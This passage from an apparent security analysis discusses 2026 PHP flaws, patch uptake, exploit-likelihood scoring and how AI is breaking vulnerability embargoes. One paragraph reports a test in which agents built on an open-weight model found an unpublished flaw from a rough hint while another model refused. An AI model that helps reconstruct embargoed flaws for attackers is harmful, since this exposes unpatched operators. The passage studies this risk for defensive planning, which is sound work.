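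There were few break-ins at first because a reliable exploit was hard to write, not because operators patched quickly. A count by the scanning company Censys, which Greig cites, found the fix on only about 1 million of some 42 million PHP services reachable online on 22 October, or roughly 2 per cent. (The true share may be higher, because some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number.) The danger was still real, because VulnCheck had already built an exploit that got past the main obstacle, and the alarm gave operators a reason to patch before criminals could do the same.

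EPSS could not have scored the flaws on 17 October, because they had no public CVE record. Once the records appeared, both flaws had a CVSS score of 9.2, and the news coverage made a ranking almost unnecessary. The case is more useful as a warning about how analysts count attacks, because CISA and EPSS both include failed attempts. By that standard, attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws from the start, and a model that gave the flaws a high probability of exploitation would have been right, although hardly any of the attempts did damage.

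### When a rumour is enough

The PHP flaws were under an embargo, an agreement among the people who know of a flaw to keep it secret until a fix is ready. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, argued that AI is making embargoes unworkable. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving probes for one kind of flaw about ten minutes after OCaml developers shared a security patch for it for discussion. Such probes had usually taken a few days to appear, so releasing a fix within a week or two was soon enough.

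Madhavapeddy then tested whether AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Claude Fable refused the task, but agents using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded. So an attacker could have had the exploit well before the public patch.

The test is better evidence than the probes. Automated scanners try common attacks on websites all the time, so the timing of the probes could be a coincidence unless such probes were rare before the patch appeared. The test shows that a hint can be enough to find a flaw, but it covered only one flaw and was run by an expert who knew the code. A larger trial could give agents hints of varying vagueness about many recently fixed flaws, along with some false rumours, and measure how often they found a real flaw and how much it cost.

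If hints are enough, an embargo can fail without anyone leaking the details, and every extra person who knows adds to the risk. If each person has an independent 2 per cent chance of letting something slip, the chance of at least one slip is about 10 per cent with 5 people (1 − 0.98⁵) and 64 per cent with 50. Preparing a coordinated release of widely used software takes many people. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes a Linux kernel flaw whose finder decided the embargo had already broken and published the details with a working exploit. Jericho argues that so many suppliers depend on the kernel that a fully coordinated release is impossible.

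One response is to reveal less before a security release. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months before PHP's own embargo broke, warns that vague teasers prompt people to look for the flaw. It tells maintainers to announce only that a security release is coming and when, and never the component, the symptom or the affected versions. Madhavapeddy wants larger changes. According to a reader's summary posted under Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously, and having network companies block attacks on a flaw until operators install the patch. With private development, fewer volunteers could check a fix beforehand, so more faulty fixes might be released.

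Faster releases also mean that a fix can come out before the flaw has the CVE record that ranking tools need. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote in response that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About 75 per cent of them contained something that needed attention. GitHub had previously assigned CVE numbers to the project's flaws in two or three days but now took three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood was releasing fixes marked as awaiting a number. During those weeks attackers can study the fix, but neither EPSS nor the KEV catalogue can cover the flaw because it has no CVE number.
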